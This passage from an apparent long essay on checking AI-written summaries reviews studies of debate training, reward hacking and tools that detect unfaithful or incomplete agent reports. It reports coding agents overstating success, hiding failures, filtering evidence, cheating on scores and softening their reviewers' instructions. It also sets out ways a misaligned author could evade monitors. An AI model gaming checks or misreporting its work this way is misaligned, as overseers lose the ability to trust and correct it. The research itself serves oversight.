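Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know which practical problems have stable splits, or whether some other protocol could work without them. They suggest that future debates might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep this protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Their results concern average payoffs across many debates. These payoffs give the prover a reason to learn to answer correctly, but the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate, and the manager has one release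 to decide on. They also list other problems, including that human judges may make systematic errors and that debaters may hide information in the subclaims.

### Experiments with trained rivals

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the person who settles the last subclaim. Neither side learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim it was splitting, and the estimator kept answering near 50%, even though it had the passage.

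Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and they say this failure does not refute the theory. They also argue that the models' size doesn't fully explain it, but their evidence for this is weak because all the models were small and the debates were shallow. They did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

A simpler game worked better with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It voted eight times on whether each answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, which saw the solution and wrote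 a critique for the judge. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solver.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This pattern is known as reward hacking. A merely optimized author could develop the same way, since it learns whatever its readers reward. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6%, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important than the extra two points, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

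The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. The researchers then penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle flaws. The limit should matter less for a leak, since a file name and a line number take up little space.

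Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic pointed out specific mistakes but also used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. They accept a critic that lies because they discard it after training and keep only the solver, whose solutions should survive the harshest attack. A manager who reads the critiques herself would have to sort the real objections from the invented ones.

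Other experiments from 2026 had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues found that adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but that optimizing the critic as well added little. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with advice from one side on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was capable enough, as when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates between copies of Opus 4.6. Kenton and colleagues summarize the result slightly differently, saying that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

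None of these mathematics experiments tested omissions from a long source, because the judge could see the whole solution. Reading-comprehension debates come closer. Kenton and colleagues describe one study in which debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and a later one with more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when models had trained to win debates about a text, but not when they had trained to persuade without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents and of coding agents' work among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, but did not test either one.

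### What a rival needs

A rival AI needs the files themselves, or the original log of what an agent did, and it should get them from a record that the author couldn't edit. If it reads only the ten summaries below the release page, it can't find a leak that those summaries left out. AI reviewers that see only an author's write-up can also be persuaded by it, as a later section describes.

The rival also needs a reason to find faults. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, as the copies do in the OpenAI memo. A manager who was reassured by a colluding rival's silence could end up worse off than with no rival, just as she could with an author that suppresses every leak. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would therefore start with models that don't yet collude, train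 them through debate, and only then use debates to catch bad behavior after deployment.

Finally, a rival's errors have to differ from the author's and from other rivals'. If five critics each find 45% of leaks and their mistakes are independent, all five miss a given leak only about 5% of the time, but if they all miss the same leaks, they miss 55%, as many as one critic would alone. Adding more AI readers didn't help much in the experiment with Twitter rumors.

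Saunders et al. and Kenton et al. both used one model as author and critic, so a model can evidently find some of its own mistakes. Neither group measured which mistakes the author and critic shared. A company could measure this by planting leaks in copies of its code and counting how often the author and critic miss the same one. It could also vary the critic's starting point. A critic that groups the code by the data it handles is more likely to notice a leak between the cache and the sync than one that reuses the author's headings.

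## The case for checking each summary against its source

A rival AI helps only if it tries hard to find faults and can name the ones it finds. A company can instead use a set procedure to compare each summary with its source. The comparison can start from the summary or from the source, and one direction is much harder than the other.

A support check takes each sentence in the summary and looks for evidence in the source. A release page with 20 sentences gives the checker 20 things to look up, and the wording usually indicates where to look. To check that crash reports travel over an encrypted connection, for example, the checker reads the code that sends them. Only sweeping claims, such as "no customer data leaves the company", require a search of every file.

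A coverage check looks for facts the summary left out, so it can't start from a sentence in the summary. The checker must first decide which facts in 10,000 files matter to the release, and the files contain no standard for deciding. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where AI systems now draft summaries of patients' records and anyone checking a draft for omissions has to review the whole chart.

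### Support checks on work reports

When an AI coding agent finishes a task, it usually gives the user a work report describing what it did and what resulted. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a tool called FaithDetector to check these reports. They began with 339 claims that users had challenged in real programming sessions and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into four categories: misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong thing, overstated success, and faulty technical explanations.

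FaithDetector runs on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It receives a report and the record of the session up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each one with the record, using the four categories as a guide. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason.

The categories help because the record often contains real evidence for a slightly different claim. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The record did contain a successful health check, but it was for an older version of the code. A checker that looked only for a successful result would have accepted the claim.

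Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on 419 reports against a baseline in which the same model received the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Their main measure, macro-F1, combines missed problems and false alarms into one score and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. FaithDetector scored 93.06%, about 13 points above the baseline. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the baseline, and 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 79%.

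Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occurred because it was stricter than the human annotators. One agent reported that installing a package had created a certain file, as it normally does. The annotators accepted this claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file existed.

### A checker that favored the agent

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (September 2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with sessions from the same public collection. They tried to match the claims in agents' reports to the log of what the agents had done. Simple rules handled claims that named a file or a command. An AI adjudicator judged most of the rest, a little over half of all the claims.

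To test the adjudicator, the researchers judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The adjudicator accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The adjudicator accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers judged unsupported, but rejected only 7 of the 36 they judged supported. On the scale that Yang and colleagues used, its verdicts would score about 56%.

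Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The adjudicator judged only claims that the rules couldn't place, which were probably harder than average. Many of them were borderline even for people. In an earlier round of hand coding that allowed a verdict of "partial", coders chose it 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues left out claims that the record couldn't settle.

The tools also worked differently. The adjudicator received a claim and candidate actions from the log, while FaithDetector had the whole report, the full record and a list of typical mismatches. GPT-6 Astra found far fewer problems when it had only the one-line request, so instructions and procedure evidently matter. The model may matter too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract the claims, and may also have used it to judge them.

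FaithDetector's score may also be somewhat inflated. The same team devised the categories, annotated the test reports and built the detector, and they acknowledge that their annotations may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

The direction of a checker's errors matters as much as their number. A lenient checker is dangerous for the manager, because she will trust an unsupported claim more once it has passed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich knew to discard their adjudicator's verdicts only because they had done the hand coding. A company that relies on an automated checker needs to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

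An author that expects its claims to be checked for support can respond by writing less. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims encourages them to leave things out. They suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious, to see whether it can distinguish them. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

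A summary's author can also influence the record used to check it. In one session, an agent ran a formatting check, kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. Nothing suggests the agent meant to hide the error, but a misaligned agent could filter its own evidence the same way. The checker therefore needs the complete output, captured by software the agent doesn't control.

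### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source. Suppose a transcript reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. If the summary includes this figure, it fits the original transcript better than a version of the transcript with the figure changed to "two thirds". If the summary only mentions "a large share" of schools, the change should affect the fit less.

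The method measures fit with a language model. Let $X$ be the source, $X'$ the source with one fact changed, and $S$ the summary, which stays the same throughout. Let $\ell(S\mid X)$ be the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the summary after reading the source. The effect of the change is

$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X').$$

A large $\Delta$ suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests that it doesn't. Averaging over several replacements for the same fact makes the result more reliable.

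Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary included a fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer. They measured how often the method ranked a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. With several replacements per fact, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the language model. The best method that only read the text scored 0.64. With replacements meant for other examples, the scores dropped almost to chance, so the method responds to the specific fact.

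Unfortunately, the scores also change with harmless rewording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in one source changed them enough to reverse the ranking of the two summaries. Once the researchers subtracted this effect, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, too low to support a decision about a single page.

Someone also has to choose which facts to test, since Karkehabadi and colleagues' method doesn't cover that choice. If the manager already knows that crash reports contain email addresses, she doesn't need to learn it from the page. The method is more useful for checking many summaries against a fixed list of required facts. An author that expected the test might still defeat it by using the right words in a harmless context. For example, a sentence about better validation of email addresses could make the page depend on the source's wording without revealing where the addresses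 go.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues built, does choose the facts. It learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before AI drafting became common. The researchers had a language model label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary. A second model learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include its content. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the system lists any that aren't covered as possible omissions.

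Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 patients. At least one doctor considered 56% of these clinically meaningful, compared with 33% when a language model had judged importance directly. The two doctors agreed that 28% were meaningful, about half of those that at least one had confirmed, so even experts in the same field often disagree about what a summary should include.

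These figures show how many of the system's alarms were useful, but not how many omissions it missed. Finding that out would have required doctors to review about 580 sentences per patient. As indirect evidence, the top 100 contained, on average, only 52% of the sentences labeled as worth including. The review also contained no decoys, so nobody knows how often the doctors would have approved a fact that didn't belong in the summary.

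A software company could train a similar system on its old release notes, but the system would learn the writers' habits. If they wrote about new features but rarely about where data went, the system would rank the leak low. It would also have little basis for ranking a new kind of problem.

Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on ordinary AI-written summaries. An AI agent trying to beat it would have an advantage in software over one in a hospital, because clinicians write the notes that OmitEHR ranks, while AI agents may write the code, the comments and the release page. An agent could describe the leak in dull, routine terms so that the leak ranks low. It could also push the leak off the list by adding more than 100 items that look important.

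### Graphs built from the code

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use a fixed program, rather than the author, to do the grouping. The program, which contains no language model, reads the code or the log of an agent's session and arranges it in an *evidence-grounded behavior graph*. In code, it groups together the lines that set a condition, carry out an operation and produce a result. It then combines related groups and links them where one explicitly depends on another. A language model acting as the monitor reads the relevant parts of the graph with the original code attached and reports anything the user should check.

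The researchers tested eight monitors with and without the graph, on three tasks with 100 examples each. In the first, they had deleted several conditions from a requirements document, and the monitor had to identify what the code did that the document no longer specified. In the second, the document was complete, but the code contained five changes that violated it and still passed all the existing tests. The monitor had to find the changed lines and explain their effect. The third used real sessions that ended with a user objecting to something the agent had done. The monitor was given only what came before the objection and had to find the decision that led to it.

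The table gives the average scores of the eight monitors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the monitor had to do | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify behavior missing from the requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Locate silently changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Explain what the changes did | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Cite evidence for the disputed decision | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped monitors find the right lines much more than it helped them understand what those lines did. It also helped with long inputs, where monitors without it did worst. Even with the graph, the average monitor cited none of the right evidence in more than four out of ten sessions.

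Real oversight would be harder in one respect, because the manager doesn't know whether her release contains a problem. The monitors' instructions stated that the code contained exactly five changes, or that the session contained a decision worth raising.

Of the three coverage checks, this one deals best with an author that chooses convenient module boundaries, because the graph doesn't depend on them. If the sync calls the cache, the graph can link them even though the release page lists them under different headings. An author that also writes the code can still influence what the monitor sees. The monitor initially sees only the code that matches the requirements document and the code directly linked to it, so the author could keep the leak out of view by connecting it to the rest of the program through several intermediate steps. The monitor can search for other files, but it needs a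 reason to do so.

### Descriptions that cannot omit a bad state

All of these checks can miss things, but for some properties of a program, a summary can provably leave out nothing of a certain kind. The computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. An analyzer built this way works through the code with simplified descriptions of the values, and at every step the description must include everything that could really happen. This avoids running the program on every input, which would usually take far too long.

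One simple description is an interval, which gives only the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a billing function receives a quantity $q$ between 1 and 100 and computes

$$a=q+20,\qquad b=a-q.$$

The analyzer adds 20 to both ends of the interval for $q$, so $a$ lies between 21 and 120. For $b$, it has to allow for the smallest $a$ with the largest $q$ and the reverse, which gives

$$b\in[21-100,\;120-1]=[-79,\;119].$$

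If the function later divides by $a$, the analyzer can guarantee that $a$ is never zero. If it divides by $b$, the analyzer raises an alarm because the interval for $b$ contains 0. The alarm is false, since $b$ is always 20. The analyzer can't deduce this because it has discarded the fact that $a$ and $b$ both depend on the same $q$.

An analysis is *sound* if its description allows every state the program can reach. Let $R$ be the reachable states, $D$ the states the description allows, and $B$ the bad states. Soundness means $R\subseteq D$, so if $D$ contains nothing from $B$, the program can't reach a bad state. A sound description may also allow states that never occur, which can cause false alarms.

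This guarantee holds for the top description however many layers there are, as long as each layer's description allows everything that the layer below allows. The descriptions become vaguer toward the top, but they can't lose a bad state the way a chain of ordinary summaries can lose a fact.

A sound analysis covers only the property it tracks, and tracking intervals doesn't show where email addresses go. To check that, the analyzer could track whether each value might come from customer data. It would mark the addresses as they enter the program, along with anything computed from them, including the log and the crash report. It would raise an alarm when marked data left the company, wherever the author had drawn the module boundaries. It would also flag a harmless total of how many customers had signed up, so somebody would have to approve exceptions.

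An author can't make a sound analyzer miss a reachable bad state, provided the analyzer has no bugs and correctly models the outside software that the program uses. But the author can write code so convoluted that the analyzer reports the leak among 2,000 false alarms. A company whose code comes from AI agents can deal with this by making them rewrite the code until the alarms are gone. The manager then doesn't have to work out which alarms are real, although she still has to control the list of exceptions.

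### Proofs that a machine checks

A machine-checked proof can establish more specific claims. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so an obfuscated argument would not pass. Nobody has to trust the proof's author or read the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem means what its readers think. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, for which division rounds down, so the result is the provable statement that 3/2 = 1.

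*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, started at Google DeepMind, of more than 7,500 mathematical statements written in Lean. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used the collection's version of Problem 124, one of many problems posed by Paul Erdős, and an AI system called Aristotle proved it. The statement turned out to contain an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the assumption, but Lean's kernel would also have accepted a proof that did, and that proof would have settled an easier problem than the one Erdős posed. By 2026, contributors had corrected 291 statements in the collection that did not capture the intended mathematics.

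Another project shows that an AI system's review of its own work may help little. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's self-review. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. A person eventually found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

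In that case, the failed proofs at least gave a warning. A statement that is true but weaker than intended gives none, because its proof succeeds. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such statements in a widely used set of competition problems. Some left out part of the original problem or added an assumption that made it easier. Others covered only non-negative numbers when the problem asked about all real numbers.

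*AIProver* (2026) addresses these errors with instructions to compare the original theorem and the Lean version in both directions. The AI system first checks coverage by going through the original clause by clause and identifying the corresponding part of the Lean statement. It then checks support by looking for anything in the Lean statement that has no basis in the original, which would have exposed the extra assumption in Problem 124. Both checks are feasible because the source is a single theorem and every clause of it matters. However, the system that wrote the Lean statement also does the comparison, and self-review missed all three errors in *AI4SLT*.

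A person therefore still has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that finds these definitions. It collects every definition the theorem's statement uses, then the definitions those use, and skips anything that appears only in proofs. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this cut 227 items to 14. If those 14 are right, and so is Lean's standard library, the theorem means what it should. The list shrank much less where a project consisted mostly of definitions. For five theorems about a digital signature scheme, the average reduction was only 27%.

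An author that wanted to mislead the manager would hide the problem in a definition. Suppose the release page includes a machine-checked theorem that no customer data leaves the company, and the code defines "customer data" as names, addresses and payment details. If "addresses" covers only postal addresses, the theorem is true even though the leak remains. The manager has a much better chance of catching this than of finding the right file among 10,000, because she knows she must read the definition. If the proof is about a simplified model of the software, someone must also check that the model matches the code the company will release.

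### Questions and boundaries that the reader sets

Whoever writes both the theorem and the proof can choose a theorem that avoids the problem. This is harder when somebody else has written the theorem first. *Formal Conjectures* already contained reviewed Lean statements of several famous open problems when claims to have solved them appeared in 2026. One of these claims was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial functions. Mathematicians could check formal proofs against the existing statements, which nobody could have adjusted to suit the claimed solutions.

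The manager could do something similar by writing her questions before she sees the release page. Yang and colleagues suggest questions for reviewers of work reports, such as whether the evidence belongs to the version in question and which operating conditions the agent has tested. These help her check claims the report makes, but to find omissions she needs to ask about the system itself. She might ask which data leaves the company, who receives it and which file sends it. If every release page has to answer these questions, she can see which answers are missing, and a support check can test the others for false statements.

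A fixed question also makes it clear what counts as relevant in a coverage check. The checker only has to decide which of the 10,000 files send data out, rather than what matters in all of them. Sumers and colleagues worked under similar conditions at Anthropic, where summaries written to detect harmful use were almost always complete enough for that purpose.

Authors will learn any question that stays the same from one release to the next. An honest author will then answer it more carefully, but a misaligned one will look for a harmful change that the question doesn't cover. The manager can make this riskier for the misaligned author by adding a few questions after the page is submitted. An author that also wrote the code could still have planned ahead, but it could not have tailored the page to those questions.

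She can set module boundaries in advance too. She might require one set of summaries grouped by function and another grouped by the data the code handles, which would put the cache and the sync in the same module. A program that traces customer data could assign files automatically, to stop the author from putting them in the wrong group. A simpler rule would be to keep the boundaries from the previous release unless a person approves a change. Good engineering sometimes requires moving boundaries, so this rule would cause some delay, but it would also draw attention to each move.

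### The cost of checking

The amount of work in a support check depends mainly on the length of the summary. Yang and colleagues scored about six claims per report on average, and a release page might contain a few dozen.

Coverage checks cost more because they involve the whole source, but they are still cheap compared with a person's time. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds per patient and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much, or less than a dollar for roughly 580 sentences. If each of the 10,000 files has 30 sentences, checking them all at that price would cost about $500 at most. By the earlier estimate, a person would need 417 hours to read them.

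Human review takes far more time. If a checker listed ten possible omissions for every 580 sentences, as in the doctors' review, the manager would have more than 5,000 to consider. At a minute each, they would take about 86 hours. That is a fifth of the time needed to read everything, but still more than two working weeks. She could look at only the top 100, but then she would depend on the checker to rank a rare leak highly.

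Sound analysis and proofs require most of their human effort at the start. Someone has to define customer data, decide which transfers are acceptable, and often restructure the code so that the analyzer can handle it. For a product that changes every week, each release may still take little human effort, because the definitions can stay the same while the agents produce new code and new proofs. The manager reads the definitions carefully once, and then only needs to read what has changed.

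## Do AI-written reports already leave out what matters, and why?

Checking summaries takes time and money, so it helps to know how often they mislead people. There is little direct evidence about layered summaries of whole products, and the best field evidence concerns coding agents' work reports. Both studies of these reports in the previous section used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with AI agents in their own repositories, so neither study independently confirms the other. The developers had all chosen to record their sessions, and about 83% of the sessions came from a single tool, Anthropic's Claude Code.

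### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's final report with a log of the agent's file reads, edits and commands, which the surrounding software records automatically. Of the collection's 5,851 sessions, 5,115 had a usable report and log. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

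They also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. They scored these lists against the logs on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part in this test.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The matching procedure credits each claim with at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. In the median session, the report covered about 5%. An agent that wrote "I updated all twelve payment files" would get credit for one edit. The reconstruction score has a similar limit. If the language model lists four actions and all four are in the log, the score is

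$$\frac{2\times 4}{4+59}\approx 0.13,$$

which is close to the median of 0.14 that the researchers found.

A report can also mention only a small share of an agent's actions without concealing what matters. Suppose an agent performs 59 actions, one of which adds customers' email addresses to the crash reports. A report of only that action would cover 1.7% of the log and tell the manager what she needs to know, while a report of the other 58 would cover 98% and conceal the leak. To measure concealment, researchers would have to establish which actions bear on the user's decision, and neither study did this.

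Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports left out only slightly more of the agent's actions when the work had gone badly. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share left out was 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. If actions were being omitted to hide trouble, the difference should be larger.

About 63% of the claims described an action, 32% an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% something the agent had not done. Users most need to check the outcomes, but a log of actions often can't confirm them. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands in the log were text searches through the test files. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but it had only inspected existing material. Both reports would have misled a user no matter how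 many actions they mentioned.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report resembles this plan more than it resembles the log. They sorted the steps in all three records into six kinds of action, then measured what fraction of the report's claims appear, in the same order, in the plan $P$ and in the log $L$. Their index for a report $R$ is the difference:

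$$\text{Rep}=C(R,P)-C(R,L).$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it, reads it again and stops. It then reports that it updated the configuration and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, so $C(R,P)=1$, but only the edit is in the log, so $C(R,L)=1/2$. The index is 0.5, which is positive because the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

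Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan (rank correlation 0.55). When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports usually matched the log better.

This matters because a user who has approved the plan has no reason to look for changes when the report resembles it. However, part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured it. They used the same log to measure how far the agent had departed from its plan and how well the report matched the agent's actions. If their software misclassified an action, both measures could shift in the direction that produces the correlation. They found almost the same relationship after adjusting for record length, but that doesn't remove this problem. They also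 say they can't tell from their data why the drift happens.

### Claims that the record does not support

Yang and colleagues sampled one report per session and checked the claims in 435 reports against the records of the work. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

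In the separate set of 339 challenged claims that the team used to build its four categories, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. This percentage probably exaggerates how common overstatement is among all errors, because it covers only problems that users noticed, and users have little reason to complain when a feature works better than the agent said.

In many of the overstated reports, the agent had done real work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In another, an agent tested whether a plugin would start on a stand-in for the real system, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

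A third agent had to replace text boxes with drop-down menus. It changed one form and reported that "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still used text boxes. The report was false, and it also left out the remaining controls. If the agent had instead written "I updated the form and the build passes", the record would have supported every word and Yang and colleagues would have counted the report as faithful, but the user still would not have known about those controls.

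The 37% figure includes errors that would not change anyone's decision, such as one wrong count in an otherwise usable directory comparison, and leaves out reports that mislead only by omission, so it is not an estimate of how often reports conceal something. It does show that users of these agents often received assurances that the records didn't support. Correcting the problems that users noticed took an average of 4.3 further user turns and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity, although half the cases took less than 6 minutes. Yang and colleagues also cite a larger analysis of developer sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems between developers and agents.

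### One researcher's experience

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed account of the problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He draws on his own experience, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, rather than a controlled study. He often gave agents very difficult, hard-to-check tasks and let them run unsupervised for long periods. He thinks this made the problems more common and easier to see than in ordinary use.

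In Greenblatt's experience, the agents oversold their work, left out problems and declared tasks finished when they weren't. One agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the agent readily acknowledged the failure.

He asked another agent to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which was accurate but made an unfinished job sound like a design choice.

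Greenblatt also saw agents take shortcuts without pointing them out. He had several agents work separately on improving a score, then asked another model to combine their methods and explain the differences. One method got its high score by cheating. The model's summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but didn't identify the cheating as a problem. When Greenblatt asked, the model immediately said that the method cheated. By then he had spent time combining and tuning the methods.

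Separate AI reviewers helped, especially on simpler work and when told to distrust existing descriptions. But reviewers sometimes believed write-ups claiming something the agents hadn't achieved, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated looked better but accomplished less.

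This is a serious difficulty for the proposal to have a rival AI challenge each summary, because the rival may have access to the files and still accept the author's interpretation of them. Greenblatt used reviewers and tailored instructions to reduce the problems. He estimates that, where the problems were strongest, these measures solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

He thought there was about a 70% chance that these behaviors would become much rarer within a year, but that similar problems would probably persist in work that even experts struggle to judge. Anthropic has since released newer models, so his account is not direct evidence about current ones.

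### Disagreement over what the behavior means

An employee of an AI company who had sometimes described current systems as fairly well aligned wrote a long reply in the comments under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The employee accepted much of Greenblatt's description and came to believe that the behavior was more common than they had thought. But they attributed it to simple learned habits, such as playing up successes and leaving out failures. They thought this was less worrying than a model that plans to evade oversight, because it is easier to detect and the model will generally admit the problem when asked.

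Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He had not seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 seriously try to cover up mistakes, but some of what they did made mistakes less visible, and he suspected this was partly intentional. He was less sure that anyone would notice very rare cover-ups, and pointed to an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, which had shown such behavior.

The two therefore agree on most of the observations but differ more on how reassuring the absence of obvious scheming is. Another commenter thought that Greenblatt's description of "subconscious" drives understated the problem, because models doing their best to get whatever training rewarded would behave the same way.

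### Ordinary compression

The simplest explanation is that a short report has to leave things out, and a limited author sometimes chooses the wrong things. This explains most of the 9.4% figure. It may also explain some of the drift toward the plan, since a plan is a convenient outline for condensing a long session.

A small pilot from 2026 suggests that AI summaries can omit important facts even when there is room for them and the model can recognize their importance. The researcher wrote six positive status reports, each mentioning one urgent problem in passing, such as a backup job that still copied a retired database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o then summarized them. When the instruction was only to summarize, a second model that read just the summary identified the urgent problem in 38% of GPT-4o-mini's summaries and 62% of GPT-4o's. When the instruction also asked for anything that needed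 attention, the second model identified the problem every time. The pilot used six invented reports, older models and a single rater, so the percentages could be very different in real work. Still, if a few extra words in the instruction are enough to restore a fact, its omission probably doesn't reflect a settled aim to hide it.

Compression is a weaker explanation for the false claims, because "Tests not run" is as short as "All tests pass". An agent may lose track of what it has tested over a long session, but such mistakes should sometimes make the work sound worse than it was. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job. Neither field study counted how often agents understated their success, so the size of this imbalance is unknown.

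### Training that rewards apparent success

If evaluators can't tell a finished task from one that only looks finished, training rewards both. Greenblatt suspects this is the main cause of the behavior he saw, because it was most common in work that is hard to grade.

Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training can have this effect without anyone intending it. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Wu and colleagues used to train their book summarizer, to questions about long texts and to programming problems. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

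After the training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 points in the programming task. In the reading task, the models learned to invent or select supporting evidence. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own simple tests despite being wrong.

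These models are old, but later experiments have found the same problem when AI systems do the evaluating. The mathematics solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic is one example. Yang and colleagues cite another, Qwen-AgentWorld, which learned to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

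This evidence shows that training, the suspected cause, can produce unfaithful claims, and it explains why the errors would tend to favor the agent. It doesn't prove that training caused the unfaithful claims in SWE-chat, because the developers of those models have not published a comparison of reports from models trained with and without the relevant rewards.

### Deliberate concealment

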